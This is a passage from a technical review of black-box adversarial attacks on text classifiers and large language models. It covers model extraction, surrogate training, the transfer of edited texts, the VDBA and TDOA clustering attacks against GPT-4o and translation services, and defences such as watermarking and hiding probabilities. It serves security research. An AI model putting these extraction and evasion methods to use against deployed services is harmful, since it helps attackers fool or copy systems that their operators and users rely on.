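| BoolQ | 471,350 | Wikipedia | Probabilities | 76.1 | 72.7 | 84.7 |

On SST2, a surrogate trained on random words did almost as well as one trained on real sentences. On BoolQ, training on random words failed altogether, and the surrogate trained on 9,427 Wikipedia queries was less than five percentage points more accurate than always giving the more common answer, which is right 62.1% of the time.

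On SST2, the random-word copy repeats roughly 70% of the victim's mistakes. The victim is wrong on 6.9% of sentences and the copy on 9.9%, and the two disagree on 7.2%. With only two classes, these numbers imply that both models are wrong on about 4.8% of sentences. Some of these sentences are probably hard for any classifier, so the whole overlap can't be attributed to extraction.

Fewer queries were often enough. With a tenth of the queries, about 6,700, the Wikipedia copy of the SST2 victim was still 89.6% accurate, but the random-word copy fell to 75.9%. Real sentences are therefore most useful to an attacker whose queries are limited. Increasing the number tenfold, to about 670,000, improved neither copy.

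Writing the queries required some knowledge of the task. For MNLI, Krishna and colleagues made the second sentence of each pair by replacing three words of the first. When they paired unrelated Wikipedia sentences instead, the copy's accuracy was only 52.03%, because the victim almost never answered that the second followed from the first, so the copy had hardly any examples of that class to learn from.

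Pretraining probably explains much of the success with meaningless text. BERT already represents ordinary language, so the attacker only has to teach it the victim's task. Krishna and colleagues tested this on SQuAD, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They used the victim's answers to train a smaller network that lacked BERT's pretraining. Its F1 score, which measures overlap between predicted and correct answers, was 79.5 when the queries were real SQuAD questions and 58.9 when they were nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages. A BERT copy trained on the same nonsense queries scored 86.1.

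A copy can also agree with its victim on ordinary texts but differ from it on other kinds. The same SQuAD copy's answers matched its victim's with an F1 of 86.6 on real questions, but only 59.2 on new nonsensical questions like those it had trained on. An attacker's edited texts fall between natural language and nonsense, so agreement on unedited reviews may overstate how well a copy predicts the victim's response to edited ones. Krishna and colleagues did not test whether edits that fooled their copies also fooled the victims.

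### Queries from the victim's domain and from elsewhere

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested both extraction and transfer on four victim models. Two classified the sentiment of Trustpilot and Yelp reviews. The other two classified texts by topic, using AG, a news collection with four topics, and Blog, a set of blog posts with ten.

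The attacker queried each victim with Amazon reviews or with news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The number of queries ranged from a tenth (0.1x) to five times (5x) the number of texts in the victim's training set. For comparison, He and colleagues also trained copies on the victims' training texts, labelled with the victims' answers. The table gives the accuracy of the victims and the copies in per cent.

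| Query texts | Budget | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Victim model) | – | 85.5 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| Victim's training texts | 1x | 86.5 | 95.7 | 94.5 | 96.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.1x | 80.0 | 92.4 | 86.6 | 36.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.5x | 84.2 | 93.3 | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 1x | 85.3 | 94.1 | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 5x | 85.8 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
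| News articles | 0.1x | 79.2 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 18.0 |
| News articles | 0.5x | 84.2 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 32.9 |
| News articles | 1x | 84.2 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 83.1 |
| News articles | 5x | 85.5 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 87.6 |

Reviews generally worked better for copying the review classifiers, and news articles for copying the news classifier. More queries partly made up for a poor match. On Yelp, using five times as many news articles brought the copy to 93.1%, still below the 94.1% it reached with the smaller number of reviews.

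On Blog, a small number of queries can produce a poor copy. The victim had only 7,098 training texts, so a 0.1x budget is about 710 queries, and at that size the news-trained copy got fewer than one post in five right. With about 3,550 queries, the copy trained on reviews got 84.6% right and the one trained on news articles only 32.9%. Blog has ten topics, and queries from the wrong source may produce too few examples of some of them. The 0.1x budget gave the Yelp attacker about 52,000 queries, so these budgets are hard to compare across victims.

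Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, measured how much vocabulary the queries shared with each victim's test texts. When the number of queries equalled the size of the victim's training set (1x), the source with more overlap gave better results for all four victims, but the amount of overlap did not predict the size of the advantage. Reviews covered 47.21% of the Blog vocabulary and news articles covered 44.76%, yet the two sources gave very different results at 0.5x.

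Chen and colleagues also queried the victims with new texts from the victims' domains. Copies trained on the answers reached 95.64% on Blog and 94.38% on AG, close to the copies trained on the victims' own training texts. An attacker who can find similar texts therefore gains little from having the training set itself.

### From accurate copies to edits that transfer

He and colleagues then attacked the copies and submitted the edited texts to the victims. Their main attack, Adv-BERT, uses the copy's gradients to find the most influential words and misspells them, for example by swapping letters or imitating a typing mistake. They also attacked the copies with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms and doesn't use gradients. The queries were news articles for AG and Amazon reviews for the other three victims. The table gives the percentage of edited texts that transferred.

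| Victim | Copy accuracy, 1x | Copy accuracy, 5x | Adv-BERT, 1x | Adv-BERT, 5x | TextFooler, 1x | TextFooler, 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 85.3 | 85.8 | 48.6 | 47.3 | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| Yelp | 94.1 | 95.0 | 35.5 | 43.3 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| AG | 90.5 | 92.3 | 47.5 | 53.6 | 18.5 | 24.9 |
| Blog | 88.2 | 92.8 | 64.9 | 76.5 | 34.7 | 64.4 |

More queries improved transfer on every victim except Trustpilot, where they hardly improved the copy either. Transfer improved most on Blog, where the copy also gained the most accuracy.

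He and colleagues present Adv-BERT's lead over the other attacks as evidence that extraction makes the victim more vulnerable. The comparison can't establish this, because every attack ran on a copy trained on the victim's answers. The attacks also make different kinds of edits, so Adv-BERT may lead because misspellings transfer better than synonyms. A fairer test would run one attack on two surrogates trained on the same texts, one with the victim's labels and the other with human labels.

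Copies with nearly the same accuracy could differ greatly in how well their edits transferred. He and colleagues used BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, to copy six AG victims built on different pretrained models. The copies' accuracy ranged only from 89.27% to 90.48%, but transfer ranged from 27.7% against a RoBERTa-large victim to 47.5% against another BERT-base. This fits what Papernot and colleagues found with images. An attacker can measure a copy's accuracy on any labelled texts, but this is little help in choosing which copy to use.

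Matching the victim's architecture also seems to matter more for transfer than for accuracy. Krishna et al. found that on MNLI, the attacker got a more accurate copy by starting from BERT-large even when the victim was BERT-base. He et al. also saw a small gain in accuracy on AG, from 90.5% to 90.7%, but transfer fell from 47.5% to 37.2%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture could therefore choose the more accurate surrogate and get a worse attack.

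### Generated texts and victim-labelled word rankings

An attacker can also train a model to write the queries. In *A Data-Free Substitute Model Training Method for Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Chen and Shen (2023) do this with DaST-T, which adapts a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a model that generates examples trains in competition with a second model. DaST-T's generator produces texts at random, the victim labels them, and the surrogate learns from the labelled texts. Another component varies the generated texts so that they cover the space of possible inputs faster. The attacker then runs an existing white-box attack on the surrogate and submits the resulting texts to the victim.

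Chen and Shen report that their method performs better than other black-box attacks and uses fewer queries. It needs no real dataset, but the victim model must still label the generated texts. Krishna and colleagues' random words also require no real dataset, and they need no generator, so they are a natural baseline for judging what the generator adds.

Hossam and colleagues' new version of Explain2Attack needs real texts but no human labels. The selector network that ranks words now trains on the victim's probabilities instead of dataset labels, so it learns which words affect the victim's predictions. The replacement stage is unchanged.

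| Victim | Dataset | Texts used to train the selector | Accuracy under attack, dataset labels (%) | Accuracy under attack, victim labels (%) | Queries per text, dataset labels | Queries per text, victim labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | IMDB | Yelp | 0.59 | 0.57 | 402.5 | 345.6 |
| WordCNN | Amazon | IMDB | 4.12 | 4.11 | 351.7 | 337.8 |
| WordLSTM | IMDB | Amazon | 0.05 | 0.08 | 440.2 | 652.7 |
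| WordLSTM | Amazon | IMDB | 2.51 | 2.37 | 368.7 | 336.0 |

The attack already fooled these victims almost every time, so its success rate could rise only slightly. The number of queries per text fell in three cases and rose by almost half in the fourth, which the paper does not explain.

The query counts in the table also exclude the queries needed to label the selector's training texts. Victim labels saved the WordCNN attack on IMDB about 57 queries per text, so an attacker who had the victim label all 560,000 Yelp training texts would have to attack nearly 10,000 texts before the method saved any queries overall. For WordLSTM on Amazon, where the selector trained on 25,000 texts, the attacker would have to attack about 765.

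Another variant uses the victim's labels for only 5,000 texts from the victim's own test set. Queries per text fell by 20 in one case and 11 in another, and rose slightly in the other two. The loss function is odd because it compares the surrogate's output on a text from one dataset with the victim's output on a text from another. If these pairs are random, the surrogate would minimize its loss by predicting the victim's average output every time, and the selector would learn nothing about individual words. The small gains are therefore weak evidence that the selector learned from the victim.

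### What the queries cost

The cost of queries rarely prevents extraction. Krishna et al. estimated that their queries would cost $62.35 for SST2 and $387.82 for MNLI at the prices Google's language service charged at the time. He et al. estimated that one query per training text would cost from $7.10 for Blog to $520 for Yelp at Google's prices, and three times as much at IBM's.

Whether extraction saves queries depends on how many texts the attacker wants to change. TextFooler needs about 182 queries to attack one short film review when it queries a BERT victim directly. The 67,349 queries used to train the SST2 copies would be enough to attack about 370 such reviews, and a tenth as many queries would be enough for about 37. An attacker with fewer texts would use fewer queries by attacking the victim directly, and would probably succeed more often, since many edits found on a copy don't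 transfer to the victim. Surrogates that need fewer labels, such as the 50 that Wang and colleagues collect, start saving queries after fewer texts.

The two methods also produce different patterns of queries. A direct attack sends hundreds of near-identical versions of one text, often ending with one that the victim misclassifies. Extraction sends many unrelated texts, and the attacker can send them before choosing a text to attack. A service that checks only for near-duplicates would miss extraction, although the volume of queries could still attract attention. Papernot and colleagues note that several users could divide the queries among themselves.

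### Defences against extraction

Krishna and colleagues tried a defence in which the service detects suspicious queries and gives them random answers. They trained a classifier to separate real MNLI inputs from the Wikipedia-based queries, using the victim model's internal representation of each input and its raw class scores. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on new queries of the same kind, 99.1% on random words and 87.4% on real inputs with shuffled words.

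This defence works only if the attacker's queries look different from those of ordinary users. Amazon reviews sent to a sentiment classifier are fluent and on topic, and they were enough to copy the Trustpilot and Yelp victims. A stricter detector would also give random answers to legitimate customers who write about unfamiliar subjects. Krishna and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows about the detector could design nonsense queries that evade it.

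They also tested watermarking, in which the service deliberately gives wrong answers to a random 0.1% of queries and records them. A copy trained on these answers memorises some of the errors, which the service's owner could later use to prove the theft. On MNLI, a copy trained for ten passes over the data repeated 87.2% of the planted errors, compared with 2.8% for a copy trained without them. The watermarked copy's accuracy fell by just one percentage point.

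Watermarking can expose a competitor who sells a copy of the victim model, but it does little against an attacker who wants to fool the victim model. That attacker has no reason to make the surrogate public, so the service's owner never gets to test it for the watermark.

Changing the probabilities affects the attack more directly. He and colleagues tried a temperature τ, which changes how confident the victim appears without changing its predicted class. If zₖ is the victim's raw score for class k, the service returns

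p(k) = exp(zₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

With two classes, a probability of 0.94 becomes 0.63 at τ = 5 and 0.996 at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches 0, the answer becomes a hard label. He and colleagues also tried adding random noise of strength σ to the probabilities, which can change the predicted class. The table gives the percentage of Adv-BERT's edits that transferred, with the victim's accuracy in brackets.

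| Answers returned | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged probabilities | 48.6 (85.5) | 35.5 (95.6) | 47.5 (94.5) | 64.9 (97.1) |
| Hard labels | 40.2 (85.5) | 21.6 (95.6) | 33.0 (94.5) | 51.4 (97.1) |
| Smoothed, τ = 5 | 58.7 (85.5) | 36.1 (95.6) | 53.3 (94.5) | 66.7 (97.1) |
| Noise, σ = 0.20 | 49.7 (85.4) | 25.4 (95.5) | 35.4 (94.3) | 52.2 (95.4) |
| Noise, σ = 0.50 | 28.3 (63.2) | 16.6 (87.8) | 20.0 (76.4) | 32.8 (62.2) |

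Hard labels reduced transfer by 8 to 15 percentage points without affecting the victim's accuracy, though between a fifth and a half of the edits still transferred. Krishna and colleagues found that copies trained on hard labels were almost as accurate as copies trained on probabilities, and concluded that hiding the probabilities is not a viable defence. That conclusion holds for theft, where the goal is an accurate copy. The hidden probabilities seem to matter more for transfer, perhaps because they show how close each text is to the decision boundary.

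Smoothing the probabilities made the attack stronger on all four victims. This may be because a very confident victim returns probabilities close to 0 and 1, and smoothing makes the differences between texts easier for the surrogate to learn.

Only strong noise reduced transfer more than hard labels did, and it made the service much worse for everyone. The copies lost less accuracy than the victims. At σ = 0.50, the Trustpilot victim's accuracy fell to 63.2%, while the copy trained on its noisy answers reached 82.7%. Random errors in individual answers probably cancel out over thousands of training texts, but an ordinary user sees each one.

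A defender who accepts that the attacker will get a copy can still try to make the victim harder to fool. Papernot and colleagues tested this on digit classifiers by adding adversarial images to the victim's training data. When the training images had pixel changes of 0.15 and the attack used changes of 0.4, direct white-box attacks fooled the victim 43.29% of the time, but images made on a surrogate fooled it 71.25%. The training had made the victim's gradients less useful for finding its errors but had not removed those errors, and an attacker could still find them with the surrogate's gradients. Training with changes of 0.3 reduced the surrogate attack's success rate to 10.30%.

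## Surrogates trained on cluster labels

Limiting queries or hiding probabilities does not stop an attacker who never queries the victim model for labels. Such an attacker can also avoid human annotation by using a clustering algorithm to label the auxiliary texts.

Two attacks from overlapping groups of researchers work this way. *No Query, No Access* introduced VDBA (Victim Data-based Adversarial Attack) in May 2025, which uses only the victim texts and public pretrained models. Wang and colleagues described TDOA (Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack) in September 2025, which also uses the victim model's answers for 50 texts.

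### K-means on eight reviews

Both attacks use K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The attacker gives it a set of embeddings and a number of groups k, and it looks for k centres that make this total small:

total = Σ over texts of ‖e − c(e)‖²

Here e is a text's embedding and c(e) is the centre nearest to it. The algorithm starts from k trial centres. It assigns every text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats these two steps until no text changes group.

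The table shows eight short reviews with invented two-dimensional embeddings. The algorithm uses k = 2 and starts with its centres on "I loved every minute" and "A tedious film".

| Review | Embedding | A reader's label | Group after first round | Final group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film | (8, 6) | Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Superb acting | (9, 4) | Positive | 1 | 1 |
| I loved every minute | (7, 5) | Positive | 1 | 1 |
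| Not dull for a second | (4, 4) | Positive | 1 | 2 |
| A tedious film | (1, 2) | Negative | 2 | 2 |
| An awful script | (2, 1) | Negative | 2 | 2 |
| I wanted my money back | (2, 3) | Negative | 2 | 2 |
| Dull and far too long | (1, 4) | Negative | 2 | 2 |

In the first round, "Not dull for a second" has a squared distance of 10 from the first centre and 13 from the second, so it joins the praise cluster. The centres then move to (7, 4.75) and (1.5, 2.5). The squared distances are now 9.56 and 8.5, so the review switches to the complaint cluster. The centres move again, to (8, 5) and (2, 2.8), and after that nothing changes.

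The final grouping wrongly puts the positive review "Not dull for a second" among the negative ones. K-means produces this grouping because its total is 16.8, lower than the 22.75 for the correct grouping. The algorithm uses only distance, and an embedding model that gives the word "dull" a lot of weight could easily place this review near the complaints.

The attacker uses the group numbers as pseudo-labels and trains a classifier to predict 1 or 2 from the text. Seven of the eight training labels match what a reader would say. The exception is "Not dull for a second", which the surrogate model puts with the complaints. This error matters most if the attacker wants to change that review, because the attacker will then look for edits that push it towards the praise. The victim model probably labels the review positive already, and making it look more like praise will not change that label.

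Such errors also tend to occur near the boundary between the two final groups. That boundary is 0.9 units from "Not dull for a second" and 4.4 units from "A tedious film", so a small edit is more likely to move the first review across it. A search on the surrogate will therefore often succeed on the texts whose pseudo-labels are least reliable.

### VDBA: no labels and no queries

VDBA applies this procedure to the victim texts themselves. A pretrained model converts the texts into embeddings, K-means splits them into two clusters, and the attacker trains a binary classifier on the texts with their cluster numbers as labels. The attacker then searches for edits using only their own models, and sends nothing to the victim model until the edited texts are ready.

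The surrogate therefore trains on the same texts it will help to attack. It only needs to give sensible predictions for edited versions of its training reviews, not to classify unfamiliar ones. This removes the domain shift that affects surrogates trained on appliance reviews or news articles, but the auxiliary data can never be larger than the attacker's list of targets.

The main experiments used SST5, which contains sentences from film reviews graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and Emotion, which contains Twitter messages labelled with six emotions. VDBA's attack success rate (ASR) was 52.08% and 45.03% in its two tests on SST5, and 43.15% and 42.05% in its two tests on Emotion. Against GPT-4o, it was 35.37% and 27.65%. The highest ASR against any large language model, in experiments that included Qwen2 and several GPT models, was 45.99%.

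The 52.08% in the abstract of *No Query, No Access* is the attack success rate (ASR) itself, although the abstract's phrase "ASR improvement" could be read as a gain of 52 percentage points over earlier attacks.

These rates are high for an attack that uses no labels from the victim, but they reflect more than pseudo-labelling. VDBA also trains a hierarchy of surrogates and chooses among edits from several attack methods. A plain two-cluster classifier with one search method should do worse.

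### TDOA: 50 answers from the victim model

Wang and colleagues designed TDOA for victim models whose outputs do not fit a fixed list of classes. Some classifiers return several labels for one text, such as "joy", "surprise" and "love". A large language model asked to choose among six emotions may answer with a seventh, such as "happy".

Both behaviors cause problems for an ordinary surrogate. Most attacks edit a text until the most probable label changes, but a victim that returned three labels may still return the other two. The surrogate's training data also can't cover every possible answer. A classifier that can return any combination of six emotions has 63 possible answers, but TDOA's attacker is allowed to label only 50 texts. If the victim can invent labels, the number of possible answers is unlimited.

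TDOA avoids this problem by using coarse labels. It can group an unlisted answer such as "happy" with "joy" and "love", and the surrogate only has to predict from a short, fixed list of groups.

The attacker sends 50 victim texts to the victim model and records the labels. A pretrained model called T5 turns each text into one vector and its labels into another, and the attacker joins the two end to end. The squared distance between two joined vectors is a simple sum:

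‖Eᵢ − Eⱼ‖² = ‖textᵢ − textⱼ‖² + ‖labelsᵢ − labelsⱼ‖²

Two items are close if their texts are similar and the victim gives them similar labels. K-means divides the 50 joined vectors into three clusters, which serve as coarse labels. The surrogate learns to predict the coarse label from the text alone.

The label part can correct the mistake in the earlier example. Suppose the attacker queries the victim model on all eight reviews and adds its answer to each vector as a third number, 5 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". "Not dull for a second" becomes (4, 4, 5). In the second round, its squared distance from the centre of the positive reviews is still 9.56, but its squared distance from the centre of the complaints grows from 8.5 to 33.5, so it stays with the positive reviews. Using 1.1 instead of 5 would have been enough.

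It is less certain how much the surrogate learns from the coarse labels. It is a transformer with 12 layers, each 768 units wide, roughly the same dimensions as BERT-base. Wang and colleagues train it for three passes over the data in batches of 32. With 50 texts, each pass has two batches, so the parameters are updated only six times. Six updates might teach a pretrained network a broad distinction, but they would hardly change one that starts from random parameters. Wang and colleagues do not state which kind they used, and the answer affects how much of the attack's success can be attributed to the clusters.

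After training, TDOA ranks and replaces words as in the "tedious film" example at the start. It tries to raise the probability of the farthest label, which is the coarse label whose texts are on average least similar to the victim text.

### Scoring an attack on several labels

With one label per text, an attack either changes it or doesn't. With several, Wang and colleagues count the share of the original labels that disappear. They call the average the label intersection attack success rate, or LI-ASR:

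LI-ASR = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |Yᵢ ∩ Y′ᵢ| / |Yᵢ|

Yᵢ is the set of labels the victim assigns to the original text i, Y′ᵢ is the set for the edited version, and n is the number of texts. If the victim outputs "joy, surprise, love" before the edits and "surprise, sadness" after them, one of the three original labels remains and the text scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If every text has exactly one label before and after, the measure equals the ordinary ASR.

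Adding new labels doesn't change the score. A message that goes from "joy" to "joy, anger, fear" scores 0, although many users of the classifier would consider that a serious error. The average also doesn't show how the lost labels are distributed across texts. An LI-ASR of 40% could mean that two texts in five lost all their labels or that every text lost two labels out of five.

For large language models, the paper uses the ordinary ASR, which counts any change of label as a success. If a model answers "happy" for the original message and "joy" for the edited one, the attack counts as successful. The paper describes no step that merges synonymous answers, so some of its successes against language models may only be changes from one synonym to another.

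The multi-label victims were three public classifiers trained on GoEmotions, a collection of comments labelled with emotions. They classified texts from Emotion and SST5. The table gives the LI-ASR in per cent for TDOA and the best competing attack, with hard-label attacks listed separately from those that also have access to probabilities or gradients.

| Texts | Victim model | Best hard-label rival | Best rival with more access | TDOA, one version | TDOA, five versions |
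|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | BERT | 24.88 | 34.08 | 42.32 | 67.30 |
| Emotion | DistilBERT | 24.91 | 39.04 | 52.87 | 76.31 |
| Emotion | RoBERTa | 28.16 | 33.65 | 41.55 | 66.24 |
| SST5 | BERT | 19.82 | 28.34 | 32.11 | 50.77 |
| SST5 | DistilBERT | 24.45 | 37.56 | 46.09 | 69.65 |
| SST5 | RoBERTa | 22.24 | 28.36 | 29.34 | 43.32 |

TDOA leads in every row, even against attacks that use more information about the victim. Part of the lead arises because the other attacks stop once the victim's most probable label changes, which may remove only one of three labels and score a third of a point. A fairer comparison would run them until all the original labels were gone.

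### Results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

Wang and colleagues attacked the two language models with one edited version of each text and with five, counting the attack as successful if any of the five worked. The table compares their ASR with that of the two strongest rivals. CE Attack gets the language model to output its confidence, and Emoji Attack adds sequences of emoji. The figures in brackets are average queries per text.

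| Texts | Victim model | CE Attack | Emoji Attack | TDOA, one version | TDOA, five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | GPT-4o | 58.0% (16.9) | 49.9% (8.8) | 40.8% (1) | 63.7% (5) |
| Emotion | GPT-4.1 | 60.3% (15.2) | 46.0% (9.5) | 50.3% (1) | 75.2% (5) |
| SST5 | GPT-4o | 55.6% (12.1) | 49.6% (9.7) | 32.0% (1) | 56.1% (5) |
| SST5 | GPT-4.1 | 66.8% (16.2) | 45.3% (9.1) | 50.8% (1) | 80.7% (5) |

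When TDOA submits only one version of each text, it does worse than CE Attack in every comparison and worse than Emoji Attack against GPT-4o. The paper's claim that TDOA outperforms methods restricted to fewer than 30 queries per text does not fit these results, since both rivals averaged fewer than 17. TDOA's real advantage is that it needs only one query per text, which was enough to fool GPT-4.1 about half the time.

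With five versions, TDOA does best in all four rows, though by only half a percentage point for GPT-4o on SST5. The extra versions help less than they would if each succeeded or failed independently. If each of five versions had an independent 40.8% chance of fooling GPT-4o, at least one would succeed 92.7% of the time, but the actual figure was 63.7%. Versions of the same text evidently tend to fail together, perhaps because all five come from one surrogate and its errors on that text affect them all.

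GPT-4.1 was easier to fool than GPT-4o in every TDOA test, by 10 to 25 percentage points. The paper offers no explanation.

Wang and colleagues also attacked two ordinary classifiers that return one of the five SST5 grades. With one edited version of each text, TDOA fooled DistilBERT on 50.6% of texts and RoBERTa on 42.5%. Five versions raised these rates to 82.68% and 76.8%. VDBA's rates on SST5, 52.08% and 45.03%, are slightly higher than TDOA's with one version, although VDBA used no answers from the victim. Against GPT-4o, TDOA's two rates with one version average 36.4%, higher than VDBA's average of 31.5%. The attacks differ in their surrogates, their search methods and the number of texts they train on, so none of these gaps can be attributed to the 50 answers.

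A test in the TDOA paper gives better evidence about the coarse labels. Wang and colleagues replaced the clustering-based surrogate with models that seemed more similar to the victim. They used other classifiers trained on GoEmotions for the multi-label victims, and Claude, another large language model, for the GPT models. On average, LI-ASR fell by 26.15% and ASR by 22.95%, presumably in percentage points, while similarity rose by 0.01.

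Surprisingly, 50 clustered texts produce a better surrogate than the victim's own training set. This may be because small edits too easily change the label predicted by a classifier with many fine classes. An edit that changes the surrogate's label from "joy" to "excitement" ends the search, even though the victim's prediction may stay the same. With three broad groups, the search has to go further before the surrogate's label changes. The Claude comparison is harder to interpret, because TDOA ranks words by the surrogate's probabilities and the paper does not explain how it obtained them from Claude.

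### Treating translation as classification

The same idea also applies to machine translation if every possible translation of a sentence counts as a label. Wang and colleagues tested this on Google Translate, Ali Translate and Baidu Translate. They measured the relative decrease in BLEU, a score for the overlap between a machine translation and a reference translation. A decrease of 0.40 means the score fell by 40%.

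On all three services, TDOA with five versions did more damage to English-to-French translation than any of three rival attacks. Its largest lead was on Ali Translate, where it scored 0.49 and the next-best attack scored 0.38. From English into Chinese, TDOA led on Google Translate, tied on Ali Translate at 0.64, and lost on Baidu Translate, where it scored 0.60 and the rival PROTES scored 0.68. PROTES changed the sentences much more, with a similarity score of 0.669 compared with 0.870 for TDOA.

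According to the abstract, TDOA surpasses earlier results "by up to 0.64" on this measure. As with VDBA's 52.08%, that number is the score, not the margin, and the largest margin in the results is 0.11.

### Does a change of coarse label change the fine label?

VDBA and TDOA both assume that if an edit changes the coarse label that the surrogate predicts, it should also change the finer label that the victim model returns. Wang and colleagues call this the coarse-grained label transfer attack hypothesis.

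Under two conditions it is a matter of logic. Let v(x) be the victim's label for text x, let g(v) be the coarse group that contains that label, and let s(x) be the group that the surrogate predicts. The conditions are that

1. every fine label belongs to exactly one group, and
2. s(x) = g(v(x)) for the original text, and s(x′) = g(v(x′)) for the edited one.

If s(x) ≠ s(x′), the victim's labels for x and x′ belong to different groups, so the labels must differ. The converse does not hold, because going from "joy" to "love" changes the fine label but not the group.

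Wang and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a message that a language model labels "happy" and a coarse surrogate labels "positive". If an edit shifts the message to "negative" for both models, the language model must change its label, because "happy" is not a negative emotion. The attack then succeeds.

Another of the paper's examples breaks the first condition, because clustering assigns "surprise" only to the negative group although the label suits both pleasant and unpleasant messages. The victim classifier labels a message "disappointment", "annoyance", "remorse" and "surprise", and clustering puts it in the negative group. An edit then makes the surrogate classify the message as no longer negative. The victim may drop the first three labels, but it can keep "surprise", in which case the text scores 0.75. If "surprise" had been the only label, the attack would have failed completely.

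Neutral texts can also make the method fail, as *No Query, No Access* acknowledges. SST5 has a neutral grade, but with only two clusters, neutral sentences end up on both sides of the boundary. One new word might be enough to move "The film runs for two hours" from one cluster to the other. The surrogate's prediction would then change while the victim's stayed neutral. VDBA's additional surrogates are meant to catch such cases near the boundary.

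The second condition is more doubtful. In the "happy" example, the message has become negative, so any competent classifier would change its answer. An attacker instead wants the models to misclassify a text whose meaning hasn't changed. "A plodding film with a dire script" is still a negative review. If the surrogate calls it positive, the surrogate is wrong, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect the same mistake from the victim. For successful adversarial texts, the condition therefore depends on the usual hope that errors transfer from one model to another.

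Coarse labels may still make that hope more reasonable. An edit that pushes a text out of a broad group probably has to change more of the evidence for the original label than an edit that moves it between two neighbouring emotions. The results with the GoEmotions surrogates are consistent with this. A direct test would take only the texts whose coarse label changed on the surrogate and measure the share whose label also changed on the victim, which is the fooling rate described earlier. Wang and colleagues instead report ASR over all attacked texts, including those for which the search reached the similarity limit before the surrogate's label changed.

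### Why the number of clusters had opposite effects

More clusters lowered the ASR in VDBA, which uses two clusters, but raised the success rates in TDOA. The table gives TDOA's averages with one edited version per text.

| Clusters | LI-ASR, multi-label victims (%) | ASR, GPT models (%) | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.84 | 38.03 | 0.976 |
| 3 | 40.71 | 43.47 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 46.56 | 50.40 | 0.947 |

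An untargeted search succeeds when the surrogate assigns the text to any other cluster, whereas TDOA aims for the farthest one.

If six reviews lie at −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 on a line from very negative to very positive, K-means with two clusters separates the negative reviews from the positive ones at 0. A review at −2 has to move 2 units to change clusters, and by then it looks positive. With four clusters, one possible result is {−3}, {−2, −1}, {1, 2} and {3}. This puts another boundary at −2.25, only 0.25 units from the review at −2, so an untargeted search will probably cross that one instead. The surrogate's label then changes, but the victim receives a review that looks only slightly more negative than before.

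A search for the farthest label goes in the opposite direction. The farthest centre from −2 is at 2 with two clusters and at 3 with four. The additional clusters therefore give the search a more extreme target, and the nearby boundary on the negative side no longer diverts it. Wang and colleagues explain both the higher success rates and the lower similarity this way.

This explanation cannot be quite complete, because TDOA aims at the farthest label but stops as soon as the surrogate predicts any label other than the original one. In the example, a review that starts at −2 and moves right would leave its cluster at 0 whether there were two clusters or four, so the edits need not become larger. Yet the average similarity fell from 0.970 to 0.947 when the fourth cluster was added, close to the limit of 0.94 at which the search ends without success. Many texts may therefore have reached the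 limit without changing the surrogate's prediction. Four clusters leave about 12 training texts for each coarse label, which could make that prediction harder to change. If so, some of the extra success came from changing more of the text. The improvement from two clusters to three is more convincing, since ASR rose by 5.4 percentage points while similarity fell by only 0.006.

The labels may contribute as well. TDOA's clusters depend partly on the victim's outputs, so a third or fourth cluster can match a distinction the victim makes, such as between anger and sadness. VDBA's clusters depend on the texts alone, so its extra groups may be unrelated to the victim's classes, and moving a text from one group to another need not change the victim's output. Results for different numbers of clusters with the farthest-label search switched off would show how much each cause matters, but Wang and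 colleagues did not report them.

Whatever the search method, only so many clusters can help. If the victim has five classes and the surrogate has six clusters, at least one class must be split between clusters, and an edit can then move a text from one cluster to another without changing the victim's label. TDOA's tests did not reach this point, because they used at most four clusters, while SST5 has five classes and Emotion has six.

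### Later versions, peer review and follow-up

VDBA and TDOA are preprints, and neither appears to have a peer-reviewed version. The TDOA paper reads like a draft in places. Its introduction has the placeholder "XX" in place of the maximum ASR in ordinary classification, and the paper spells the attack's name three ways.

A related attack, CEMA, did pass peer review, at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao et al., 2025) combines clustering with several surrogates to attack systems that perform more than one task. It turns the problem into text classification, trains a surrogate for that simpler problem and relies on the edits to transfer to the other tasks. Four of its five authors also worked on VDBA. Its acceptance lends some support to the general approach, but CEMA's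 reviewers had no reason to check the results for VDBA or TDOA, and no independent group appears to have reproduced either attack.

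## What the cluster and manifold assumptions do and do not justify

Wang and colleagues justify training a surrogate on cluster labels with the cluster and manifold assumptions from semi-supervised learning, which trains classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Both assumptions concern the texts that people ordinarily write, but an attacker needs to know how the victim model classifies edited texts, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

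Semi-supervised learning can work only if the distribution of the inputs carries information about their classes. Otherwise, unlabelled data may even make a classifier less accurate, as Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) warn in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*.

### The assumptions in semi-supervised learning

According to the cluster assumption, points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. A cluster is a set of points that short paths can connect without leaving a dense region. A class may have several clusters. For example, positive reviews of films and kettles can form two distant clusters, and the assumption still holds as long as neither contains many negative reviews.

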